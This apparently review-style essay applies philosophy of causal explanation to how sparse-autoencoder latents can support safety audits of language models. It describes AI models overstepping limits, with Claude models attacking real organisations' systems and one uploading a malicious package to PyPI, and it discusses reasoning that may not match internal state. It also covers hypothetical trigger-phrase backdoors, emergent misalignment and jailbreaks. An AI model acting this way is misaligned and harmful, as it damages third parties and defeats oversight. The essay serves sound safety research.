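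Yablo replied that a general property and a more specific one can both be causes of the same effect. Being scarlet is a way of being red, and nobody thinks that a target's redness has no effects just because the target is scarlet. If the intention is related to the brain state as red is to scarlet, both can cause the reach. Christian List and Peter Menzies went further and argued that the brain state can be too specific to count as the cause, since a slightly different pattern of firing would have produced the same reach.

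The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that proportionality does not answer every form of the exclusion argument. Even if the brain state is too specific to have made the difference, it is still sufficient for the movement, and a defender of exclusion can hold that sufficiency alone makes the intention irrelevant. Proportionality can help answer that version only as part of a wider account of causal relevance.

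Most audits can rely on Woodward's more modest position that a coarse claim and a fine claim can both be true, and one can still be the better explanation. So an auditor who finds a narrow latent with a causal role has not refuted a colleague who found a broad one.

### Which variables are allowed?

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that interventionists cannot justify a preference for moderately coarse explanations. Interventionists count anything that can take two values as a variable, which allows very strange variables.

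One variable has only the values "scarlet" and "cyan". The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the variable perfectly matches whether it pecks. It met Woodward's earlier condition, read literally, as well as "red or not red" did. An interventionist could reply that a good variable should cover all the possibilities, including crimson and green. But if the pigeon also pecks when someone offers it food, tickles its chin or stimulates its brain electrically, the variable that covers the most possibilities is "red target, or food, or tickling, or electrical stimulation". By the same standard, the best explanation of a shortage of rabbits would cite a boom in foxes or a flood or hunters or rabbit influenza or an earthquake. Franklin-Hall says that explanations this general suffer from "explanatory hypoxia", since they reveal very little about what happened.

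Franklin-Hall argues that preferring stable causal relations does not favor "red" over the long "or" variable. A causal relation is more stable if it depends on fewer background conditions. The "or" variable at first depends on more conditions than "red" does, because red targets work only in the light and food may work only if air carries the smell. But those conditions can be built into the variable, as in "a red target in good light, or food in moving air", and so on through the list. The resulting variable covers every possibility and needs no background conditions, but no scientist would use it.

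Woodward replies that red targets, food and tickling are separate variables. An experimenter can tickle the pigeon without showing it a red target, and a blindfold blocks the effect of the target but not that of the tickling. A single lumped variable cannot represent these facts, so it does worse on condition 2 than an explanation with several variables.

Blanchard compares what someone can infer from each explanation of a particular peck. "Red" implies that changing the colour alone would have prevented the peck. Moving up to "red or tickled or fed" loses that information, since the pigeon may have pecked because someone tickled it. Moving from "scarlet" to "red" adds information without losing any, since changing the target to cyan, for example, is one way of making it not red.

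Both replies need more work. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* notes that Woodward still needs a precise rule for when two routes to an effect are separate, and that Blanchard's test may treat many ordinary causes as disguised lists. Another option is to allow only "natural" properties, as David Lewis's metaphysics would suggest, but Franklin-Hall suspects that this would amount to copying whichever variables scientists already use. Franklin-Hall's later paper, *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, proposes that the best explanations cite abstract factors that give little information about an event's history but do a lot to make the event robust.

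The survey also describes how a property can correlate with an effect without causing it. A coin's value goes with its size and shape, so a coin with a different value would have made a different sound when it hit the floor, but the sound depends on the coin's physical properties, not on what it can buy. A latent can likewise correlate with a behaviour without causing it. If every weapons request in a test set contains the word "synthesise", a latent for that word will fire before every refusal, even if the model refuses because of the topic. To find out whether the word or the topic matters, the auditor has to change one while keeping the other fixed.

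### Levels and purposes

Angela Potochnik argues that the right level of explanation depends on the aims of the research, and that no level is best in general. For example, a biologist can explain an animal's trait by the advantage it gave the animal's ancestors or by the genes that produce it, and each explanation leaves out what the other includes.

Putnam's argument is less decisive once the aims of explanation can vary. *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* considers a computer that fails because of a glitch in its program. An explanation in terms of the program holds for every machine that runs it, whatever the hardware. But an explanation in terms of hardware also covers failures caused by vibration, and it applies to machines that share components but run different programs. Each level is more general than the other in some respect, so generality alone cannot decide between them. Sober's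 *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* also criticises Putnam and Jerry Fodor's argument that higher-level sciences cannot be reduced to physics because many physical arrangements can realise the same higher-level state.

Woodward can accept part of Potochnik's view. Condition 2 compares explanations of a chosen effect, and people choose effects according to their interests. Once they have chosen one, the facts determine which variables it depends on and which details are irrelevant. For example, if a pigeon pecks at every shade of red, whether a red target is scarlet makes no difference to the pecking, whatever the researcher's purpose.

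Purposes may still matter after that point. John Campbell, whose view Franklin-Hall discusses, prefers variables people can already control. This favours psychological explanations of behaviour, because talking to people is easier than rearranging their neurons. Two auditors could agree on all the causes of a model's behaviour and still report it differently if one must tell a developer what to retrain and the other must tell a regulator which users could exploit it.

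### A model that always refuses and a model with a trigger

Suppose a model refuses every request about chemical weapons and answers all other questions about chemistry. An auditor wants to explain why the model refused a request about sarin, and has latents at three levels of generality. For simplicity, assume each latent fires on exactly the cases its label describes.

| Candidate cause | What happens in other cases | Result |
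|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | The latent fires on fertiliser questions, which the model answers | Too broad |
| Chemical weapons | The model refuses whenever the latent fires and answers other chemistry questions | Proportionate |
| Sarin | The latent is silent on mustard gas requests, which the model refuses | Too narrow |

The broad latent for chemical weapons is the proportionate cause. The auditor could truthfully report that the sarin latent contributed to the refusal, but a reader might wonder whether the developer had protected the model only against sarin requests. A large dictionary with separate latents for sarin, VX and mustard gas could support an equally good explanation if the auditor has the full list and knows that each latent leads to a refusal.

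Now suppose a second model behaves the same way, except that it gives the instructions if the request contains a certain trigger phrase. The latent for chemical weapons fires whether or not the request contains the phrase, so it cannot explain why the model complies with some requests and refuses others. Conditional irrelevance fails because the phrase still changes the outcome when the topic is fixed. The proportionate explanation of the compliance has to include a narrow latent that tracks the trigger.

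A latent for the exact phrase could still be too narrow an explanation, like "scarlet". If the model also complies when the user rewords the phrase, the cause is something more general, such as a claim to work for a particular organisation. The auditor can test this by varying the wording.

Topic and trigger are also separate variables in Woodward's sense, since a request can have either one without the other. A large dictionary might combine them in one latent for "chemical weapons request with the trigger phrase". That latent would predict the dangerous replies perfectly, but two separate latents would let the auditor test whether the trigger also makes the model help with malware. If it does, an auditor who reported only the combined latent would have underestimated the problem.

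In Yablo's example, nobody can make a target scarlet without making it red, but here an auditor can turn on a sarin latent and leave a chemical weapons latent off. Absorption can also leave the general latent off while the sarin latent is active during ordinary use, and turning off the general latent may then not change how the model answers sarin requests. The concept of chemical weapons would still be the proportionate cause of the refusal, but the auditor would have to pool several latents to represent it.

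Pooling brings back Franklin-Hall's problem. An auditor could combine every latent that precedes any refusal, including those for weapons, malware and self-harm. The set might predict refusals better than any single latent, but it would not show what was wrong with a particular request. Under Blanchard's test, a useful explanation of the sarin refusal should imply that the model would have answered if the request had been about something harmless and nothing else had changed.

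The proportionate granularity therefore depends on the behaviour, and the two models behave identically until somebody uses the trigger. Suppose one weapons request in 100,000 contains the trigger. A random sample of 10,000 weapons requests then has about a 10% chance of including one that does. In the other 90% or so of samples, the broad latent looks like the proportionate cause in both models. An auditor can therefore use proportionality to rank explanations of a behaviour they have already seen, but not to choose in advance which dictionary to use when looking for one.

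### Testing a coarse account with interventions

Causal abstraction is a formal way to check whether a simple account of a network is accurate enough to replace the detailed one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe the standard version. The researcher divides the network's variables into groups and assigns each group to one variable in a simpler causal model. Interventions on the groups must then correspond systematically to interventions on the simpler model's variables. If $L$ is the network, $H$ the simpler model and $\tau$ the map from one to the other, the requirement for every permitted intervention $i$ is

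$$\tau\big(L \text{ after } i\big) = H \text{ after } \tau(i)$$

Intervening on the network and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising the intervention and applying it to the simpler model.

For the model that always refuses, $H$ could have one variable for whether the request is about chemical weapons and another for whether the model refuses. The map $\tau$ sets the topic variable to 1 if any of the latents for sarin, VX or mustard gas fires. The auditor takes a request about cooking, replaces the activity of those latents with their activity on a mustard gas request, and checks whether the model now refuses. If $H$ correctly predicts the outcome of 95 out of 100 such swaps, its accuracy is 95%. Swaps between two weapons also test $H$, because it predicts that they change nothing.

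A coarse variable fails the test if its meaning is ambiguous. The standard example is total cholesterol, which combines types of cholesterol with different relations to heart disease, so the effect of raising the total depends on which type goes up. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* gives a formal condition for when a high-level variable has a definite causal meaning in terms of the low-level ones. A "chemistry" variable in the refusal example would not satisfy it, because turning the variable on could mean asking about fertiliser, which the model answers, or about nerve agents, which it refuses.

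The test's reliability depends on which interventions the auditor tries. The account of the second model that ignores the trigger would pass every swap between ordinary requests, and would fail only when the auditor swapped in activity from a prompt containing the trigger.

An explanation also has to do more than predict outputs correctly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires the explanation and the model to produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps to match as well. In David Marr's terms, explanatory faithfulness concerns the algorithm. A model might refuse weapons requests because it recognises the topic, or because it recognises that the user wants to hurt someone. Both accounts could fit the same test prompts, but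 only the first predicts that the model would refuse a historian's question about sarin. An auditor can check the intermediate steps by changing them directly and observing the effect on the output.

The choice of which maps $\tau$ to allow also matters. In 2025 Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any neural network to any algorithm. Their maps reached perfect accuracy even on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. In the extreme case where a network's activations differ for every input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the activations and compute the right answer itself, so its accuracy reveals nothing about how the network works.

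Researchers usually avoid this by requiring the map to be linear. A linear map can do much less of the computation itself, but the test then assumes that the network represents its concepts linearly. If the test fails, the coarse account may be wrong, or the network may represent the right concept nonlinearly.

The objection also applies to dictionaries. An auditor who can pool any subset of a million latents, with any threshold for each, has a very flexible map even if every latent is simple. They could find a pool that fits 100 swaps by chance, so it needs testing on new prompts. Running the same procedure on a model with random weights would show how much of the score comes from the map.

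### Description length and other explanatory virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* begins with two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and gave explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi respond by listing explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw on several traditions in the philosophy of science and give many of the virtues mathematical definitions.

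Several of the virtues bear on granularity. Accuracy is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is correct, and fruitfulness is the same for data that nobody had when they devised it. Co-explanation is how much better an explanation accounts for observations together than one at a time. If $x$ stands for all the observations, $x_i$ for a single one and $E$ for the explanation, it is

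$$\log \frac{P(x \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

A broad latent that accounts for refusals about sarin, VX and mustard gas may do well on co-explanation. Three separate narrow explanations would miss what the refusals have in common.

Simplicity is harder to define because there are several ways to measure it, and they can give conflicting results. One measure is the number of items in an explanation, which for a sparse autoencoder corresponds to the number of active latents. Another is description length, the number of bits needed to write the explanation down.

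A larger dictionary can be simpler than a smaller one by number of active latents but more complicated by description length. Take two hypothetical dictionaries, with 1,024 and 1,048,576 latents. If every latent in a dictionary has a code of the same length, identifying one takes 10 bits in the small dictionary and 20 in the large one. Suppose recording how strongly a latent fires takes another 6 bits. If the small dictionary averages 60 active latents per token, it needs 60 × 16 = 960 bits per token. If the large one averages 50, it needs 50 × 26 = 1,300 bits.

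A full comparison also has to count the bits needed to correct each dictionary's reconstruction error. The large dictionary gives a shorter total description only if its better reconstruction saves more than 340 bits per token. Likewise, replacing one latent with ten equally common ones adds about 3.3 bits whenever one of them fires, so the split helps only if it saves more than that on error correction. Past some point, adding latents no longer shortens the total description.

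Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that replacing sparsity with description length helped avoid unwanted feature splitting and gave a principled way to choose dictionary size. In the original work, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) found that the best dictionary for images of handwritten digits was of intermediate size, with latents for substantial line segments. Descriptions were longer when the latents represented whole memorised digits or tiny fragments.

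Even a principled choice of dictionary size depends on the data. If the text contains many discussions of nerve agents, having a separate latent for each agent can justify a larger dictionary, but on ordinary web text it may not. The criterion selects an efficient dictionary for a particular collection of text, which is compatible with Leask and colleagues' conclusion that no size gives canonical units. It also measures how well a dictionary describes activations, whether or not the model uses that information to produce its answers.

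Another virtue on the list addresses a temptation for auditors, which is to keep adding latents until an explanation fits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small change to it would improve the score

$$hv(E) = \log P(x \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ measures the explanation's complexity. They see a risk that explanations from sparse autoencoders are too easy to vary. Researchers often increase the dictionary size or the number of active latents without a clear justification, and latents with little effect on the model's output act as free parameters.

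The same score can favour an account that leaves out a trigger. Suppose an auditor has observed 1,000 requests about chemical weapons. A short account predicts that the model always refuses. A longer one adds that the model complies when a trigger phrase appears, which takes 40 more bits to describe. Each account assigns 99.9% probability to the outcome it predicts, so a correct prediction adds almost nothing to the total and a wrong one adds about 10 bits.

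If ten of the requests contain the trigger, the short account takes about 101 bits and the longer one about 41, so the longer one is better. If only one request contains the trigger, the short account takes about 11 bits and the longer one still takes 41. The short account then scores better, even though the auditor has seen the model give out instructions for a chemical weapon. With these numbers, the trigger has to appear in at least five requests for the longer account to score better. The calculation adds the same 10 bits for a wrong prediction whether the model mistakenly refused a student or helped someone make sarin.

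## At what level would dangerous intent show up?

A refusal is a response to one request, so an auditor can look for its cause among the latents active on that request. Suppose the auditor instead suspects that a model aims to help users make sarin while hiding this from its developer. One harmful reply could be a mistake, and it is unclear whether one latent could confirm or rule out this aim.

### Marr's levels and Craver's levels

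The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps it uses, and the hardware level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. A latent may be part of the algorithm, whereas intent seems to belong to the computational level.

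The same algorithm can carry out different computations. In *Levels*, Craver (2015) notes that a procedure for subtraction can perform division if its inputs are logarithms. Someone who saw only the procedure could not tell whether the system was subtracting or dividing. Similarly, a latent for withholding information might be active both when a model protects a user's password and when it hides a fault from its developer.

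Craver's own subject is levels of mechanism. One activity is at a lower level than another if it is part of the other activity and contributes to it. When a pool player wins a match, the contraction of an arm muscle contributes to a shot, and the shot contributes to the victory. The player's hair is part of the player but contributes nothing to the victory, so it is not at a lower level than the victory. These levels apply only within a single mechanism, so an elephant's heart is at a lower level than the elephant's circulation, but a puffin's heart is not at a lower level than an elephant.

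On this account, a larger dictionary gives an auditor more detail at the same level. A sarin latent in a large dictionary and the chemical weapons latent in a small one describe the same activation, so the first is not a working part of the second. If a model carries out a plan over several layers and hundreds of tokens, a latent from either dictionary is at most one component of the plan.

### Goals as patterns in behaviour

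Daniel Dennett held that beliefs and goals are patterns in what a system does. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he proposed that people can explain and predict some systems by ascribing beliefs to them. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of it. His example is a picture made of 900 dots, in which each row repeats ten black dots and ten white ones, and a printer has changed some dots at random. Describing the stripes and listing the exceptions takes much less information than listing every dot.

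He then imagines a chess computer built in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. No one could tell from any single cell that the computer was trying to win. An observer could predict its next move by calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, but one who realised that it was playing chess could just look for a good move. That prediction would sometimes be wrong, but it would take far less work.

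*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds that goals and beliefs belong in an explanation only when they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. This condition is meant to keep thermostats from counting as thinkers, but it is also useful in an audit. If a model always gives the wrong dose for one drug, one factual error explains every case. If it also misreports test results and switches off logging, a single aim might explain all three behaviors.

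### Does the argument against single latents work?

These ideas suggest an argument with three premises:

1. Intent is a pattern of goal-directed choice across many contexts.
2. A latent records what is active in one context.
3. A record of one context cannot establish a pattern across many.

It follows that no single latent can establish intent.

Jerry Fodor would have rejected the first premise. He held that beliefs and goals are real only if the pattern in behaviour matches structures in the brain. Dennett replied that a system can follow a rule without containing a statement of it, as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics. Another objection is that people can form an intention they act on only once. But a burglar who intends to enter a house by the door would probably try a window if the door were locked. The premise is therefore more plausible if the contexts include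 hypothetical ones, some of which an auditor can create by editing prompts.

The second premise rests on confusing a latent with one of its firings. A firing occurs at one token and one layer, although the activation there can carry information from earlier text. The latent has the same direction for every input, so an auditor can record its activity across thousands of conversations and change it in each one.

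The third premise is true of a firing considered alone. But a new firing would be good evidence if earlier experiments had shown that the latent fires before harmful choices in many unrelated settings, and that suppressing it prevents those choices. The auditor would then already know what the latent does. The argument therefore rules out inferring intent from a label and one firing, but an auditor can still use a well-tested latent as part of the case.

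Turning up a latent might produce harmful choices that the model would never make on its own, so the auditor also has to turn the latent down in the unaltered model and see whether the harmful choices stop. Even a latent that causes harmful choices may not represent a goal. For example, a latent for playing a villain could lead to bad advice about health, money and law that serves no single goal. Evidence of a goal would include the model trying another method when its first one fails.

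### Knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying

The distinction that Templeton and colleagues drew between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying calls for different evidence at each step, and intent requires more again:

| Claim about the model | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It represents lying | A latent or linear probe that distinguishes lies from honest statements in text |
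| It can lie | Convincing false statements when a tester asks for them |
| It lies | False statements that nobody asked for, on matters where other tests show it has the right answer |
| It intends to deceive | Lies that serve the same end in different settings and change when circumstances do |

A latent's firing can be ambiguous even between the first and third rows. Some latents in Claude 3 Sonnet fire both on examples of a thing and on discussion of it. One kind responds both to insecure code and to general discussion of security flaws, so the same firing could accompany a model planting a flaw or explaining how to avoid one. Templeton and colleagues changed the model's outputs by manipulating latents related to deception and power-seeking, but they say they lack rigorous ways to check whether latents capture the model's own computations.

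### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Some latents do affect a model's behavior across many contexts. The best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to ordinary questions.

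In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause using a dictionary of 2.1 million latents for GPT-4o's middle layer, with 64 active on each token. They gave the model 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour, both before and after the harmful training. They ranked the latents by how much their average activity had risen and selected 1,000 for testing.

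Wang and colleagues tested the latents by steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of a latent's direction from the model's activations. They limited the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten latents with the strongest effects. Adding these directions made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the retrained models.

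The most effective latent was a "toxic persona" latent, which fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask a model to play a character without rules. The rise in its activity perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones in the main comparison. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although those models still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when bad examples reached 25% of the training data for health advice and 75% for code.

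The toxic persona latent is broad even though the dictionary is large, so an auditor should not assume that a large dictionary has only narrow latents. But several of the other top latents concern different kinds of sarcasm, and their directions are more similar to each other than those of random latents. Feature splitting could have produced them, but Wang and colleagues could not check this with only one dictionary.

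No single latent accounted for all the misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm latents did produce factual errors. Each retrained model had its own mix of misbehaviour, and no single latent reproduced any of these mixes.

These experiments are better evidence of a shared cause than of a hidden aim. The main test graded the model's answers to questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It did not check whether the model pursued a goal over many steps or adapted to obstacles. Wang and colleagues call their case relatively easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour and could reproduce it at will. But when they ranked latents using only the training data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top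 100.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach on four open models, with dictionaries of about 131,000 to 262,000 latents. They compared models trained on subtly harmful answers with models trained on good answers in the same field, which removes changes due to the subject matter. They then used the labels to choose about 30 latents per model for steering, from the 200 that had risen or fallen most in each field.

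About a fifth of these candidates induced misalignment. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a "harmful jailbreak persona" latent made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. Steering can therefore produce much worse behavior than the training it is supposed to explain, and a strong steering effect does not measure how the model behaves without steering.

To check whether steering with any latent would cause misalignment, Vetter and colleagues tried 50 random latents from the same pool in each of three models. The random latents produced average misalignment rates of 0.06–0.20%, while those chosen by label produced 2.22–4.63%. Labels therefore helped identify latents that cause misalignment, but the size of a latent's rise in activity did not predict how well steering with it worked.

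Subtracting some latents from misaligned models reduced misalignment to about 1%. But subtracting the latents that induced the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reverse it. A latent that can cause bad behavior is not always the one causing it in a particular model, so an auditor needs to test both adding and subtracting the latent.

Other methods also suggest broad causes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews evidence that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction in their activations. It also cites work arguing that emergent misalignment and its repair are less robust than earlier reports suggested.

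### Did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

Anthropic had to deal with several of these problems at once in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which examined four cases where Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

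Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation in its written reasoning. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the attacks to a belief that the targets were simulated. The September assessment withdrew that claim because the claim relied only on what the models had written about their beliefs.

The internal evidence came from two tools, neither of which uses sparse autoencoder latents. One scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, words of doubt such as "perhaps" had raised scores at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. A raised score was only about 1.4 times as likely in the sentences of interest, so a single raised score would be very weak evidence.

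The other tool writes a paragraph describing an activation. Mythos 5 referred to a simulation in 234 of its actions, and for 44 of them (19%) the tool's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The descriptions can contain made-up details. They also called some of the model's later answers rationalisations, but this may have meant only that the model was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic considered these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

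Behavioural tests were more informative. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded this in its reasoning at only 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but that does not show that it did so at the time.

Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, after adding signs that the internet was real. The model noted that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%. Uploads by the original route stopped only when the edited output stated outright that the host was on the public internet. A perfect detector for the thought "this might be real" would have done little to help an auditor predict what the model would do next.

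Even a clear belief that the target was real made little difference to the behavior of Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in another incident. The model said that the company was real in 89% of its answers, but said in 75% that it had permission to proceed. With added evidence that the company was real, it accessed the company's systems in 67% of runs, compared with 69% without that evidence. A notice forbidding access reduced the share to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. A dictionary without a latent for permission would have missed the belief that mattered here, however finely its latents distinguished real from simulated settings.

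One internal reading may not settle what Mythos 5 believed. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question included a promise that its reply would stay private, and in 13% otherwise. On Dennett's view, the model's belief is whatever pattern best predicts its answers and actions, and that pattern may be untidy. Fodor would expect an internal structure to give a clearer answer. An auditor can report what changed the model's conduct without deciding between these views.

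### Narrow latents and capability

Narrow latents are more useful for investigating capability than intent, because dangerous capabilities often depend on specific knowledge. A latent for a particular step in making a nerve agent shows that the model represents that step, which an auditor could not infer from a latent for chemistry. But the model may represent the step without being able to explain it correctly or combine it with the others.

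Craver's distinction between aggregates and mechanisms helps explain the gap. Rearranging the cells in a brain region would not change its mass, which is an aggregate property, but the region would no longer process information. Competence similarly depends on how pieces of knowledge work together. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the whole task in only about 35% of attempts ($0.9^{10}$), even if a dictionary has an accurate latent for every step.

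A missing latent doesn't prove incapacity either. Claude 3 Sonnet could list London boroughs for which its largest dictionary had no latent. An auditor can use narrow latents to decide which abilities to test, and then ask the model to perform the task. If the model succeeds, it has the capability, whatever latents were found. If it fails but has a latent for the relevant knowledge, the auditor has reason to try better prompts or further training before reporting that the model lacks the capability.

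## Which dictionary sizes have worked best on safety tasks?

If dangerous capabilities depend on specific knowledge, a larger dictionary with narrower latents should help a developer find and remove that knowledge. Removing chosen knowledge from a trained model, called unlearning, is the most direct test so far of how dictionary size affects a safety task.

### Unlearning

In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) trained dictionaries of about 4,000 to 64,000 latents on every layer of four small language models. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about fictional authors. Because these authors are invented, the models had learned about them only through fine-tuning.

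For each author the model was supposed to forget, the researchers took every latent's average activity on questions about that author and subtracted its average on questions about the authors to keep. They then turned down the 50 to 500 latents with the largest differences while the model was running. They scored the result by its selectivity,

$$S = \frac{\Delta_{forget} + \epsilon}{\Delta_{retain} + \epsilon}$$

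where each $\Delta$ is the rise in the model's prediction loss on one set of authors and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A selectivity of 3 means that the loss rose three times as much on the forgotten author as on the others. These are the averages over all layers:

| Latents | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
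| 8,000 | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16,000 | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32,000 | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 64,000 | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries helped in the two largest models and slightly hurt in the smallest. The rise in selectivity in GPT-2 Medium is doubtful, because the last figure has a margin of ±0.86. A second calculation, based on median perplexities (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text), also showed no rise, with a selectivity of 2.5 for the smallest dictionary and 2.4 for the largest.

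A higher ratio can also come with more damage. In Llama, the smallest dictionary raised perplexity by 8.2 on the forgotten authors and 3.0 on the others, while the largest raised it by 132.7 and 23.8. The larger dictionary was more selective, but it did about eight times as much harm to knowledge the model was supposed to keep. These figures don't show which dictionary removes more at the same level of harm, which is what a developer would want to know.

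Hatua and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries help when they separate the latents for forgotten authors from those for the others. They measured this with the Jaccard overlap,

$$J = \frac{|F \cap R|}{|F \cup R|}$$

where $F$ is the set of latents with any average activity on the forgotten author and $R$ is the same for the retained authors. If eight latents are active on both, one on the forgotten author alone and one on the others alone, the overlap is 8/10, or 0.8. Suppressing a shared latent is likely to damage both kinds of knowledge.

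They first computed the overlap for the 2,048 latents that best distinguished each forgotten author. Between the smallest and largest dictionaries, the overlap fell from 0.90 to 0.47 in GPT-2 Large and rose from 0.89 to almost 1 in GPT-2 Small, which fits the changes in selectivity. Llama fits less well because its overlap and selectivity both rose between 4,000 and 16,000 latents, with overlap going from 0.91 to 0.95.

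The fixed cutoff complicates the comparison. A group of 2,048 is half of the smallest dictionary, so it must include many latents that barely distinguish the authors, but it is only 3% of the largest. When the researchers counted all active latents instead, the overlap in GPT-2 Medium fell only from 0.90 to 0.81, compared with 0.97 to 0.46 under the cutoff. In Llama it fell from 0.94 to 0.33. Better separation may plausibly explain the gains in the larger models, but the overlap does not predict selectivity closely.

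The study's main weakness is that sparsity may have changed along with dictionary size. For the GPT-2 models, the weight on the sparsity penalty was 16 times smaller at 64,000 latents than at 4,000. For Llama the weight stayed fixed, but Hatua and colleagues describe the penalty as applying to average activity. If that average is taken over latents, a fixed weight puts less pressure on each latent as the dictionary grows. They give no L0 values, so the gains could come from having more latents or from more of them being active at once. The abrupt jump in GPT-2 Large between 8,000 and 16,000 latents might also reflect a change in how training went.

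The study does not cleanly isolate model scale either, because Llama belongs to a different family and its dictionaries had a different training recipe. Selectivity varied a lot between layers in every model, with no pattern to tell a developer which to choose. The study also includes no comparison with unlearning methods that don't use latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier attempt to remove knowledge of bioweapons, which found latents less effective than simpler methods.

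### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether latents could detect users' harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. This is a different target from a model's hidden aims. The team counted a request as harmful even if a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) got the model to comply.

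The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some had jailbreaks added, and others contained harmful text inside a harmless task, such as counting the words in the text. The researchers tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that had not appeared in training. They had expected detectors built on a few latents to do well on these prompts, because using fewer latents leaves less room to pick up accidental patterns.

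A linear probe on layer 20 had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit even the training set. Groups of five or more latents came close to the probe on familiar prompts, and about 20 latents could fit the training set, but these groups did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. An audit that relies on several latents is therefore likely to do worse than one that uses a probe when users change tactics.

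Dictionary latents do worse than the linear probe partly because the dictionary discards information. A probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the activation lost only 0.002 AUROC on familiar test prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data reduced the loss on unfamiliar prompts to 0.039 and closed about half the gap between latents and the linear probe.

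Smith and colleagues offer several other possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. If so, even a perfect dictionary would have no small group of latents for it, and it would be a poor target for latents at any dictionary size. Or the model may represent the right concepts and the dictionary may have learned them badly, for example through feature absorption. The experiment was designed to compare latents with probes, not small dictionaries with large ones, so its results can't distinguish between these two explanations.

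The comparison was also slightly unfair to latents. The researchers had used latents to find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as questions appearing only in the harmless set. They removed these differences before training the probe, which might otherwise have learned them too.

Smith and colleagues also mention a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat latents at detecting deceptive behaviour.

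### Size and sparsity on 113 detection tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues, whose evaluation Peng and colleagues review, varied dictionary size from about 16,000 latents to a million. They trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks on the latents of public dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they selected the latents whose average activity differed most between the two answers.

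Averaged over everything else, dictionary size made almost no difference, though smaller dictionaries did slightly better. Dictionaries with a higher L0 did better, as did classifiers that used more latents. These results usefully separate the effect of size from that of sparsity, but an average over 113 tasks could hide opposite effects on different tasks. The tasks include detecting toxic language and hate speech, but most have little to do with safety, such as identifying an athlete's sport.

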